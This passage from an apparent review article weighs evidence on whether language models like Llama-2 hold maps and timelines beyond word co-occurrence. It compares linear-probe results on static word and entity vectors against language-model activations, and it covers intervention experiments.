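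The gap between GloVe and Llama-2-7B is large, and larger than it looks from the R² values. GloVe leaves 53 per cent of the variance in latitude unexplained, and Llama-2-7B leaves only 12 per cent. In a separate test with random splits, the median error in latitude was 12 degrees (about 1,300 kilometres) for GloVe and 3 degrees for Llama-2-7B. In longitude, it was 34 degrees for GloVe and 8 for Llama-2-7B. The gap is narrower for dates, where Llama-2-7B's median error was 101 years, a little over half of GloVe's.

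The static scores are also slightly inflated, because Barenholtz leaves out names that contain no word in a method's vocabulary. GloVe covers 85 per cent of the places, word2vec 88 per cent and fastText 92 per cent. If GloVe's probe predicted the mean for the missing places, and these were as widely scattered as the rest, its average R² for the two coordinates would fall from 0.50 to about 0.42. Llama-2-7B scores 0.88 with or without those places. Coverage of the historical figures is nearly complete, so the omissions do not affect the scores for dates.

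Averaging seems particularly crude for these names. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", which Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged as "Iowa's Dallas County". An average of *Iowa*, *Dallas* and *county* would mix the right state with a city in Texas. A language model can use *Iowa* to interpret *Dallas*, while the average gives both words equal weight. Some of both methods' success on this dataset comes from having the state in the name, since the state is part of the answer.

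### Longer vectors

Llama-2-7B might have done better simply because its activations contain 4,096 numbers per name, compared with 300 in the static vectors. Barenholtz therefore also compared vectors of equal length by reducing each set to its 300 strongest principal components. He still concludes that the language models have a clear advantage.

Reducing activations in this way may put the language model at a disadvantage, because the strongest components capture the largest differences between names, and these need not be geographical. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first few components of Llama-2's activations separated different kinds of item, such as towns and natural features.

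A language model's fixed input vectors can be compared with the activations in its later layers without such a reduction, because both have the same number of dimensions. Barenholtz averaged the input vectors over all the tokens of a name, as he did with GloVe's word vectors, but the averages still did worse than the later layers. He concludes that part of the improvement across layers comes from combining the fragments of a name, and most of it from processing them in context.

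This is good evidence that length alone does not explain the scores. It is weaker evidence about static vectors in general, because a token's input vector is shared by every word that contains the token, whereas GloVe has one vector for each whole word. If a model splits the name of an invented town, Dunmere, into *Dun* and *mere*, for example, neither token's vector is specific to the town, and neither is their average.

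Another result suggests that static vectors of 300 numbers are enough for much better scores. Entity vectors of that length, one per Wikipedia article, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

### More text

The models differ even more in the amount of training text than in the length of their vectors. GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens, word2vec on about 100 billion, Pythia on 300 billion and Llama-2 on 2 trillion, more than 300 times as many as GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest Llama-2, and found a striking gap between the two families. They suspect the difference in training text caused it.

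Static vectors also improve with more text. Barenholtz used the smaller of the two GloVe versions that Konkol and colleagues compared, and he did not test LSA, which did best in their study. His baseline therefore probably understates how well static vectors can do.

The kind of training text may matter as much as the amount. Word2vec was trained on many times more text than GloVe and did better on places, but it did worse on dates. One likely reason is that Word2vec's text was all news, while GloVe's included Wikipedia, which has far more about medieval bishops and ancient generals.

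Nobody has trained GloVe or word2vec on Llama-2's training text and tested the vectors on these datasets, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the network and how much from the text. Barenholtz acknowledges that his design cannot separate the effects of corpus size, training objective, architecture, context and vector length.

### How the preprint changed

Earlier versions of Barenholtz's preprint made static vectors look much closer to language models, but their scores came from small sets of cities, including one of 272 in an analysis that the revision has dropped. Those versions reported R² values between 0.71 and 0.87 for city coordinates, while Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 to 0.91 for language models.

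The first version notes that choosing cities by whether their names were in the vocabulary may have favoured easy cases. Word vectors work best for well-known cities with distinctive names. The larger dataset has railway stations, counties and buildings, many with names made of common words. The static vectors' scores for coordinates fell sharply on these places, while GloVe's score for dates hardly changed between the small and large sets of people.

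The revised comparison is much more reliable, because every kind of vector is now tested on the same items and the test sets contain about 7,000 items. It is still a preprint by a single author, and other researchers have not yet confirmed the scores for static vectors. The code and derived data are public. The results for Llama-2-7B closely match Gurnee and Tegmark's, which is a useful check on the half of the work that overlaps with theirs.

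### Accuracy grows with model size

The result of comparing static vectors with one or two language models depends on which models are chosen. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed models of many sizes on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, from families including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. They gave each model the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted a ridge probe to the activations at the last token of the place's name.

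R² rose consistently with model size in each model family, and even the smallest models gave recognisable maps of the world. BERT-large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times larger. Two multilingual families did slightly worse than expected for their size, though their training text presumably covered more of the world.

Larger models also have longer vectors, which Godey and colleagues tried to rule out as the cause. They joined each vector to a copy of itself, doubling its length without adding information, and the scores became slightly worse. This test cannot show much. If a probe gives a number the weight w, it can give each of the two copies w/2 and make the same prediction, which reduces the ridge penalty from w² to 2 × (w/2)² = w²/2. Doubling the vector is therefore equivalent to halving the penalty, and a probe with a well-chosen penalty should score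 the same. The concern about larger models is that their additional numbers are all different, and the test doesn't reproduce this.

Accuracy that improves with model size fits both readings of a decoded map, because a larger network can store more associations about more places and can also build a better map. The distributional account predicts that accuracy should depend on how much text there is about a place, and Godey and colleagues found some sign of this when they counted country names in a sample of Pythia's training text. Errors tended to be smaller in countries mentioned more often, though the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. The population of the place made no difference. This is weak support for the distributional reading over the other, because any system that learns geography from text should do better with more of it.

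The improvement was also uneven. Errors fell on every continent as the models grew, but they became less equal across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For example, if the errors in two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 4 and 10, both improve, but the second error goes from 2 times the first to 2.5 times. Godey and colleagues describe the growing inequality as larger models being more biased, but it could equally mean that additional capacity helps most where text is already plentiful.

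Scaling Llama-2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters improves the results on world places and historical figures only modestly, removing about a quarter of the variance that the smaller model's probe leaves unexplained for both coordinates and dates. The gains are larger for New York City and for news headlines, but nobody has reported scores for static vectors on those datasets. Obscure structures within one city would be a hard test for averaged word vectors, since names such as "Borden Avenue Bridge" consist mostly of words used everywhere.

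### Models newer than Llama-2

Barenholtz tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B, and he says the baseline should be compared with much larger ones, which may do more than sort places and people coarsely. Llama-2-70B, which scored 0.91 on places in Gurnee and Tegmark's tests, is already further ahead of the static vectors than the 7B model is.

We found no study that reports probe accuracy for both static vectors and a language model newer than Llama-2 on the same places or people. Karkada and colleagues examined word vectors alongside the newer Gemma 2, but they compared the shapes formed by years and American states, not how well a probe located the same items.

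Work on newer models may also use different probes. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small neural network on each layer of specially tuned language models to predict coordinates from descriptions of places. A nonlinear probe like this one can recover information that a ridge probe misses, so a difference between the paper's scores and GloVe's 0.50 could come from the probes as well as the vectors. In the 2021 comparison, replacing the linear probe with a neural network reduced word2vec's error by 835 kilometres.

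## What the language models' advantage consists of

For the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, averaged GloVe vectors account for about half the variance in the coordinates, while Llama-2-7B's activations account for 88 per cent. The language model's advantage could come from working out which place an ambiguous name such as "Dallas" refers to, putting the place in the right country, or locating it more precisely within that country. Better word associations should be enough to sort places by country, but if the model had a map, one would expect it to also capture the order of towns within each country. Barenholtz tried to measure these three possible sources of the advantage separately.

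### Knowing which place or person is meant

A static entity vector avoids the problem of shared names because it belongs to a single Wikipedia article. *Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai et al., 2018) describes a program that learns such vectors with an extended version of skip-gram. The program learns word vectors from neighbouring words. It also trains each article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles connected to it by links. It ignores tables and infoboxes, the panels of facts beside many articles, so it does not learn from coordinates printed there.

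Barenholtz found entity vectors for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the historical figures, and compared every kind of vector on only those items. As a control, he also averaged the Wikipedia2Vec word vectors for the words in each name. These averages come from the same text and training as the entity vectors but don't identify the place or person.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
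|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors, which identify the specific entity named, close more than half of the R² gap between its averaged word vectors and Llama-2-7B on places, and nearly nine-tenths on dates. They tie with Pythia on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on dates.

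For places, the entity vectors close only a fifth of the gap to Llama-2-7B when measured by median error in kilometres. Their median error is also twice Pythia's, even though the two have about the same R². R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it a lot while barely affecting the median. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 20 degrees have a sum of squares of 403, almost the same as four errors of 10 degrees, but their median is ten times smaller. Pythia probably locates most places fairly well and puts a few on the wrong continent, perhaps because it mistakes one place for another. The entity vectors cannot make that mistake, but they locate places only roughly.

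Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the entity vectors. Each vector already stands for a particular entity, whereas a language model has to infer from the name which entity is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of Gurnee and Tegmark's places. Barenholtz therefore presents the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right entity is identified.

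It is less clear whether these associations count as word co-occurrence. Editors choose the links between articles, and articles about nearby places tend to link to each other, so a table of these links is already a rough map. When Yamada and colleagues compared similarities between entity vectors with human ratings of relatedness, leaving out the link task lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.61. Their program can train without the links, but Barenholtz does not report how well vectors trained that way predict coordinates. The R² of 0.79 shows how much static vectors can hold, but until someone tests vectors trained without links, we won't know how much of that co-occurring words alone can provide.

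Items with an entity vector are also easier for every method. Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with one and 0.70 on places without, while GloVe's is 0.48 and 0.34. The comparison between methods is still fair, but all the scores in the table are higher than they would be on the full dataset.

Language models can use context to resolve some ambiguities, which static word vectors cannot do. Karkada and colleagues give the example of *May*. When a prompt makes clear that the word means the month, the activations for the months form a better circle at each successive stage of the network. Their theory does not cover this process. This is a real difference between the two kinds of model, but it concerns how a model processes a name, which it could do without containing any kind of map.

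### How country averages hide the order of towns

A probe can have a very high R² and still put the towns in every country in the wrong order. Suppose the invented country of Estavia has towns at latitudes 58, 60 and 62, and Morvia has towns at 8, 10 and 12. Three sets of predictions would score as follows:

| Predictions | Estavia | Morvia | R² | Within-group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country averages | 60, 60, 60 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.996 | 0 |
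| Towns in reverse order | 62, 60, 58 | 12, 10, 8 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Right order, countries 10 degrees off | 48, 50, 52 | 18, 20, 22 | 0.84 | 1 |

To calculate the within-group correlation, one subtracts each country's average from its towns' true latitudes, does the same with the predictions, and correlates what remains. A predictor that gives every town in a country the same latitude leaves no variation to correlate, so Barenholtz counts its correlation as 0.

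The real places are much like this example. Differences between countries account for 96 per cent of the variance in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6 per cent of the variance in year of death. This is why the predictor that answered with country averages did better on coordinates than any of the vectors. A predictor that answers with century averages has an R² of 1.00 for year of death, after rounding.

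Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in placing items in the right country or century. This is correct as a statement about R², but for latitude it would be correct even if Llama-2-7B located places very accurately within each country. Ordering places perfectly within countries could add no more than 0.04 to R², so nearly all of the model's lead of about 0.4 over GloVe had to come from differences between countries.

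"The right century" also overstates the accuracy of Llama-2-7B's probe, which gets closer to the right century than GloVe's does but usually misses it. Its median error is around 100 years, while anyone who knew the century of a person's death and guessed its middle year would typically be about 25 years off.

In another test, Barenholtz replaced each place's predicted coordinates with the average prediction for the country it is actually in. This erased all order within countries, yet it raised Llama-2-7B's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Doing the same with centuries raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. The order that the probe predicts within groups is therefore mostly noise, though a noisy map with some real local order would also improve, because the procedure supplies the true group and averages out random errors.

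### Order within countries and centuries

Within-group correlations measure local order directly. Within continents, Llama-2-7B's correlations are much higher than GloVe's, at 0.80 against 0.33 for latitude and 0.50 against 0.14 for longitude. Most of this still comes from country-level information, since the country-average predictor scores 0.92 for latitude and 0.82 for longitude. The correlations within countries and within centuries are much lower.

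A low correlation has two possible explanations. The vectors may hold a country marker and nothing finer, or they may hold a position so noisy that the errors swamp the differences between towns. One can estimate what the noisy position would produce. If the errors are equally large everywhere and have nothing to do with borders, the expected within-group correlation is

r = √[ w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) ]

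where w is the share of the variance that lies within groups. For Llama-2-7B's latitudes, w is 0.04 and R² is 0.88, so r should be about 0.48. The table gives Barenholtz's results, with the expected values in brackets:

| Vectors | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 (0.19) | 0.05 (0.18) | 0.05 (0.06) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 (0.34) | 0.12 (0.32) | 0.10 (0.10) |
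| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 (0.48) | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.12 (0.12) |

For dates, the actual and expected values are almost identical. A noisy timeline would also produce poor order within centuries, because the probes' errors are large relative to a century. The poor order is therefore no evidence that the vectors hold only a marker for each century.

The results for places are more informative, because every correlation is lower than expected. The probes group places by country more than an evenly noisy map would. GloVe has only about a third of the expected local order, while Llama-2-7B has about three-quarters for latitude and just over half for longitude. The calculation is rough, since errors surely differ between regions, but it suggests that Llama-2-7B's lead comes from some local geography as well as better grouping by country.

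Entity vectors fall in between. On the places they cover, their correlation within countries is 0.25 for latitude, compared with 0.36 for Llama-2-7B.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States seem to show much more order within a country. Probes trained only on American places had an R² of 0.80 to 0.86. A worldwide probe uses one set of weights for every country, and ordering the towns within a country does little to improve its fit, so it may miss local information that a national probe would use.

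But a probe on American places could likewise do well by recognising states, and some of the names in the dataset include the state. Neither study reports correlations within states. Within New York City, where all the places are in the same state, R² was only 0.22 to 0.36.

### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Barenholtz also asked whether the two kinds of vector contain the same information. He fitted a regression that predicts a language model's activations from the static vectors, and subtracted the predictions from the actual activations. For example, if a place's activations were (5, 3) and the regression predicted (4, 1), the remainder would be (1, 2). He then trained a new probe on the remainders.

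The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the activations but most of the probe's performance. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Two controls left performance almost unchanged. One removed the same share of variance along random directions, so the amount of variance removed does not explain the drop. The other repeated the procedure after giving each item another item's static vector, so the drop depends on pairing each item with its own vector.

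The size of the fall adds little to what GloVe's own score already shows. The remainders contain nothing that the static vectors can predict linearly, so in an ordinary regression their R² must equal the R² of both kinds of vector together minus that of the static vectors alone. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01, so for GloVe and Llama-2-7B's latitudes the remainder should score about 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41, which is close to the reported range. The experiment's new result is that GloVe contains hardly any geographical information that Llama-2-7B's activations lack.

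Since both kinds of vector indicate the country, Barenholtz then removed everything in the activations that a regression could predict from an item's country or century. R² fell to 0.01 or less. This was also bound to happen, because differences between countries or centuries account for at least 96 per cent of the variance in each target.

The order that survived inside countries is much more interesting. A new probe on the remaining activations had these within-country correlations:

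| Activations | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | Pythia-2.8B, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Country removed | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Country and static structure removed | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 |

Removing the country information made the local order easier to find. The new probe no longer had to separate Peru from Mongolia, so all its weights could go toward fitting differences within countries. Barenholtz's statement that every representation orders places poorly within countries is therefore true of the worldwide probe, but it understates what the activations contain. GloVe's 0.06 might also rise, but he does not report results for static vectors with country information removed.

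Some of this local order is shared. Removing static structure beyond the country lowered Llama-2-7B's correlations more than removing random directions did, by 0.07 for latitude and 0.12 for longitude, and both differences are statistically reliable. Within centuries, the same step reduced an already low correlation from 0.13 to 0.03.

Most of the order within countries remained, so averaged word vectors do not account for it, at least not linearly. Entity vectors might account for more, since averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name captures poorly what people write about the place. Barenholtz does not report the same removal with entity vectors, which would be a more demanding test of whether the language models have anything that static associations lack.

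### Leaving out whole continents and periods

When Barenholtz withheld each of five continents in turn, or each of five periods, GloVe's predictions were less accurate than the mean. The other vectors did little better on places, as their R² over all the withheld items shows:

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
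| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

When a probe was trained on four continents and tested on the fifth, Llama-2-7B's median error in latitude was 6.5 degrees for Asia, but 34 for Europe and 27 for the Americas. GloVe's error for the Americas was 19 degrees. If Llama's activations held a map with an axis that ran steadily from south to north, the probe should have placed each held-out continent reasonably well.

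This failure does not rule out a map. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit four continents in many ways, and most of them may fail on the fifth. Karkada and colleagues' theory also implies that a map derived from co-occurrence is curved, because its components are waves. A sum of waves can follow latitude in one part of the world and diverge from it elsewhere.

Withholding one country is a milder test, since its neighbours stay in the probe's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the result by proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position. Chance level is 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, withholding a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.17. The probe tended to place a withheld country in the right direction but not at the right coordinates.

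Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned geographical features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They accept that markers for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result. For example, a probe using a marker for the Andes would place Peru near Bolivia and Ecuador even if it had not been trained on Peru. Neither study withheld single countries from a probe on static vectors, so this partial success may not be unique to language models.

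*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* reports a recent experiment in the opposite direction, from locations to descriptions. The researchers trained three language models on Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, withholding parts of each city. Coordinates written as text gave the best recall of descriptions the models had seen, but a continuous numerical code for location gave better descriptions of the withheld areas. A model's recall of places it has seen is therefore a poor guide to how well it can describe the places between them. Because the models received the locations as input, the experiment provides little evidence about what they learn from ordinary text.

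When whole groups were missing, the language models kept some accuracy only for dates. Their R² values of 0.11 and 0.19 are low but positive, while all the static vectors scored below zero. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2-7B and 183 for GloVe. Llama-2-7B's median error was still 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest.

Entity vectors matched Llama-2-7B on dates when the data were split at random, but when whole periods were withheld they scored −0.27 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.19. Information about who each person is does not explain that difference. The comparison warrants some caution, because entity vectors cover only 63 per cent of the people and Barenholtz does not break down the vectors' errors by period.

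### Richer associations or structure of another kind

The distributional account easily explains the coarse part of the advantage. Countries and eras have their own vocabularies, and entity vectors show that fixed associations can sort places and people well once their identity is known. The account has yet to explain Llama-2-7B's precision on places, the order within countries that remains after subtracting static vectors, and the positive scores on missing periods.

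Llama-2's greater precision could come from more and better word associations, since it has longer vectors than GloVe and learned from far more text. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, finer position depends on the weaker components of co-occurrence, so as a model captures more of them, it should place countries correctly before towns. Recchia and Louwerse's results for American cities suggest that word counts contain this detail.

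Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their strongest components and found that a probe needed only a few to put items roughly in order, but many more to predict actual coordinates and dates. They think position must be prominent in the model if so few components reveal it. But co-occurrence vectors should behave similarly, since their strongest components also vary slowly with distance.

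The structure they propose is close to what the distributional account would predict. They conjecture that a model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, such as regions, countries and neighbourhoods, and that larger models add more points. Markers for regions, learned from regional vocabulary, could serve as those points. The disagreement is then about whether the model arranges the markers into a coherent geometry or the probe supplies the arrangement from its labels.

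Barenholtz says his comparisons cannot fully separate the two readings. For places, richer associations are the simpler explanation, because every part of the advantage sharpens something static vectors already show, and nobody has trained static vectors on comparable text. The results for missing periods fit that explanation less well. Entity vectors had the right associations for each person and matched Llama-2-7B on periods included in the probe's training, but a probe trained on them could not generalize to a period it had not seen.

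## What a full explanation would have to cover

"Co-occurrence explains it" can mean several things, and support for a modest version often passes for support for a bolder one.

### Three claims behind one phrase

The weakest version of the claim is that whatever a probe recovers from a language model came from text. This is hardly in doubt for Llama-2, which had nothing else to learn from. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, accept this for the birth years and latitudes they study. The claim would be false only if a text-trained model encoded locations that its training text neither stated nor implied. But even if the claim is true, co-occurrence may not be the explanation, because text also states facts directly. Wikipedia gives the coordinates of thousands of towns, and a model could have memorised some of them.

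A stronger claim is that pairwise counts determine how the vectors for months, years or places are arranged. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word vectors under their assumptions and think it largely holds for language models too. They point to earlier findings that language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns, so later learning may build on an arrangement that these correlations have already set.

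Changing the word order in a corpus could refute the claim that pair counts alone determine where a language model places towns. Replacing "Aldport lies north of Brayville" with "Brayville lies north of Aldport" throughout the corpus hardly changes how often any two words occur near each other. If a model trained on the altered text swapped the two towns' latitudes, pair counts alone could not have determined their positions.

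The strongest version of the claim is that fixed associations suffice for everything a probe can decode. Refuting it would require training static vectors on the same text as a language model, with one vector per identified place or person, and showing that probes still do worse on them. Existing results are some evidence against the claim, since probes on entity vectors located places less precisely than probes on Llama-2-7B and did worse on periods missing from their training data. But those vectors were trained on much less text. Barenholtz argues only that the decoding results so far do not rule the claim out.

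### The deflationary argument

His argument is deflationary, which means it aims to show that a striking result proves less than it seems to. It runs roughly like this:

1. Static vectors contain only associations between words.
2. A linear probe can decode places and dates from static vectors.
3. Language models do not differ in kind from static vectors on these tests.
4. So decoding places and dates from a language model is no evidence that it contains more than associations.

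The obvious objection to the claim about decoding is that averaged word vectors account for only about half the variance. Entity vectors do better, but someone has to specify which place is meant, and they were trained partly on links that editors chose. Barenholtz replies that his scores are a lower bound, because averaging discards word order and mixes all of a word's uses. That is a fair point, but a lower bound of 0.5 doesn't show what produces the rest of a score of 0.88.

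A harder objection to the claim that there is no difference in kind is that the tests may be too coarse to reveal one. R² is nearly the same for an exact map and a list of countries, and finer tests do show differences, such as in the order of towns within countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark report two more results that look like evidence of a shared timeline and a shared map. Withholding a century of historical figures from the probe's training data raised Llama-2-7B's proximity error only from 0.129 to 0.133. Withholding one type of place, such as natural features, raised it from 0.120 to 0.151, so a probe trained on the other types still works fairly well on lakes and mountains.

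Word associations could produce both results. A missing century shares much of its vocabulary with the centuries on either side, and a lake shares regional words with the towns around it. Neither result has a static baseline, so it is unclear how surprising they are. It is therefore safer to say that nobody has shown a difference in kind than to say that there is none.

Even if we grant all three premises, "no evidence" is too strong. A result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Suppose a model with a map would score above 0.85 with a probability of 0.8, and a model with only associations would do so with a probability of 0.4. A score of 0.88 would then double the odds in favour of the map. Static vectors show that a score of 0.5 is about equally likely with or without a map. Nobody knows how likely a model with only associations is to score 0.88,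 because nobody has trained static vectors on Llama-2's text.

### Can a word vector hold a map?

Anyone who says that static vectors contain "only associations" is assuming that associations and maps are different. A debate on LessWrong, an online forum with many AI researchers, shows how much depends on this assumption.

In the forum post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained linear probes to predict the position of landmarks on a three-dimensional globe from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres). This somewhat understates the error, because the test left out the landmarks whose country the model got wrong, about 7,000 of the 40,000. Konkol and colleagues had already predicted the same kind of coordinates from static vectors in 2017, though with larger errors, so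 the globe is not unique to language models.

A commenter on the post suspected that very simple models would give something similar. The essayist Gwern Branwen agreed that people have long extracted such knowledge from word embeddings, and added that they use this fact to argue for opposite conclusions, calling it "a modus ponens/tollens thing". Both sides accept that if a linear map in the vectors amounts to a world model, then word2vec has one. Some think it does, and conclude that even word2vec has a small world model. Others find it obvious that word2vec has no world model, and conclude that a linear map doesn't amount to one in a language model either.

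Another commenter argued that a model of reality can supply distances between places that the training text never mentions together. LSA does this too, because it gives similar vectors to cities that never appear in the same paragraph.

A map can be accurate however it was made, even if it was compiled from sailors' logs. If the number of times two place names appear together falls regularly with the distance between the places, a compressed table of those counts is still a map, though it may be a poor one. Karkada and colleagues seem to take this view. They derive the geometry entirely from text statistics, yet say that models which arrange colours or places in this way develop "a form of perceptual grounding". The theory that best supports the distributional account is therefore a bad basis for claiming that models learn only word statistics.

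A tree's rings accurately record past rainfall, but nothing in the tree uses that record. GloVe's vectors are similar, because only the experimenter's probe is used to extract positions from them. In a language model, later layers could use the positions to answer questions. A probe's score can show that the positions are there, but not whether later layers use them.

### Changing the activations to change the answer

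Researchers test whether a model uses its information about places and dates by altering its activations and checking whether its output changes. This test does not work on static vectors because they have no output.

For each of six properties, Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama-2-13B questions about 1,000 well-known people or places, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They predicted the model's own answers from its activations with partial least squares, a regression that uses a few directions in the activations. Seven directions were enough to predict its answers about birth years with an R² of 0.91.

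Next, they added varying amounts of a single direction to the activations for 100 other names and asked the model again. Without this addition, the model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. As they pushed further along the direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. Across the 100 people, the size of the push had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the year in the answer. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

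These effects are large but not very specific, because pushing along a direction for one property also changed answers about the others. The average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the rest in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.65 and 0.53 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The 0.85 average is hard to reconcile with the low figures for population and longitude. Some spillover is reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that part of what they found is a general direction for larger or smaller numbers.

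The question also came before the name in their prompts, so the activations they changed may already have contained a preliminary answer. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it states a year, but weaker evidence that it stores each person's place on a timeline and uses it for other purposes.

Gurnee and Tegmark studied single neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that ended "was written in 19", held this neuron at a series of fixed values, and recorded the probabilities of the next token. Changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade for all three works they show. They also tried nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison.

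They also set two "space neurons" and two "time neurons" to zero, one at a time, and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten passages were about climate. The loss rose most, by 2.1, on a climate code for a town with a dry tropical savanna climate, making the correct token about eight times less likely. For the other space neuron, most passages were about Europe, including a description of Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

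This suggests the neurons matter, but a neuron for tropical climate and a neuron for Europe are what we would expect if the distributional account is right. Both would correlate with coordinates without representing them. The lists also show only the worst cases, without an average effect or a comparison with other neurons.

The most direct test on places comes from Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, who used GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it a city and its province followed by "is located in the country of". Halfway through the network, they changed the city's activations in small steps so that a probe's prediction moved either towards the true coordinates or away from them. After 80 steps, the results were:

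| Direction of the change | Right country predicted | Right country in top five | Average change in right country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards true coordinates | up 0.18 percentage points | up 0.35 percentage points | +0.0118 |
| Away from true coordinates | falls to nearly zero | falls to nearly zero | −9.25 |

The score here is a logit, the number a model computes for each token before turning the numbers into probabilities. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, a rise of 0.0118 increases the odds of the right country by about 1 per cent, while a fall of 9.25 divides them by about 10,000.

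Chen and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arose because the model was already near its best, so better coordinates had little to add. Another possible explanation is that the change damaged the model. Moving the activations towards the truth stops when the probe's error reaches zero, but moving them away has no such limit, and 80 steps may have pushed them far outside their normal range. The model might then have failed at any question. Testing whether the same change harms tasks unrelated to geography would settle this, but the researchers leave that to future work.

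Their experiment on Tokyo is more informative. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then moved Tokyo's earlier activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change the classifier's answer. Coordinates therefore have some influence on the country scores, though other information in the activations evidently has more.

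None of these interventions can distinguish a map from associations, because a network can use either. Shifting the model's activations for Popper towards later dates might move him along a timeline, or it might add the associations of a modern person, from which the model infers a later year. The interventions are still evidence that the model uses at least some of the information the probes find.

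### What context adds

A model can also represent the same word differently in different sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, *May* stayed out of line with the circle of months in every layer when the prompt was only the name, but it fit the circle better once the prompt made clear that it meant the month. Karkada and colleagues show this improvement only in a plot and don't report its size.

One fixed vector for *May* cannot do this, so the example refutes the boldest claim, taken literally. It is weaker evidence against the broader distributional account, because someone could give *May* two static vectors, one for the month and one for the verb, and use the neighbouring words to choose between them.

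Gurnee and Tegmark found another effect of context. Probes predicted a news headline's date noticeably better from the activations at a full stop added after it than from those at its last word. A full stop isn't associated with any particular year, so the information must have come from the headline. An average of the headline's word vectors would also combine information from all its words, but nobody has reported how well such an average predicts the dates.

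Word order is harder to capture with static vectors. "The cup is above the book" and "The book is above the cup" have the same average vector. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a three-dimensional space in which a language model places objects from such descriptions. Pushing the activations along directions in this space changed the stated relation as intended in 74.3 per cent of cases, including all 100 for "above". But the researchers pushed the activations at the last token of the prompt, which might have made the word *above* more likely without changing where the model placed the objects.

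Other work suggests that models represent such scenes in a less orderly way. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes recovered spatial variables from a language model's middle layers with an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in those layers changed the model's answers, but the features involved differed between tasks such as relating objects and following coordinates. One would not expect this difference if the model used a single map for all the tasks.

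### Tests that would separate the readings

Barenholtz proposes tests on places that are not where their names suggest. Real examples are easy to find, such as Cairo, Illinois, and Moscow, Idaho. They would expose a method that relies on the name alone, but they would not distinguish a map from richer associations, because text about Cairo, Illinois, is full of words about Illinois.

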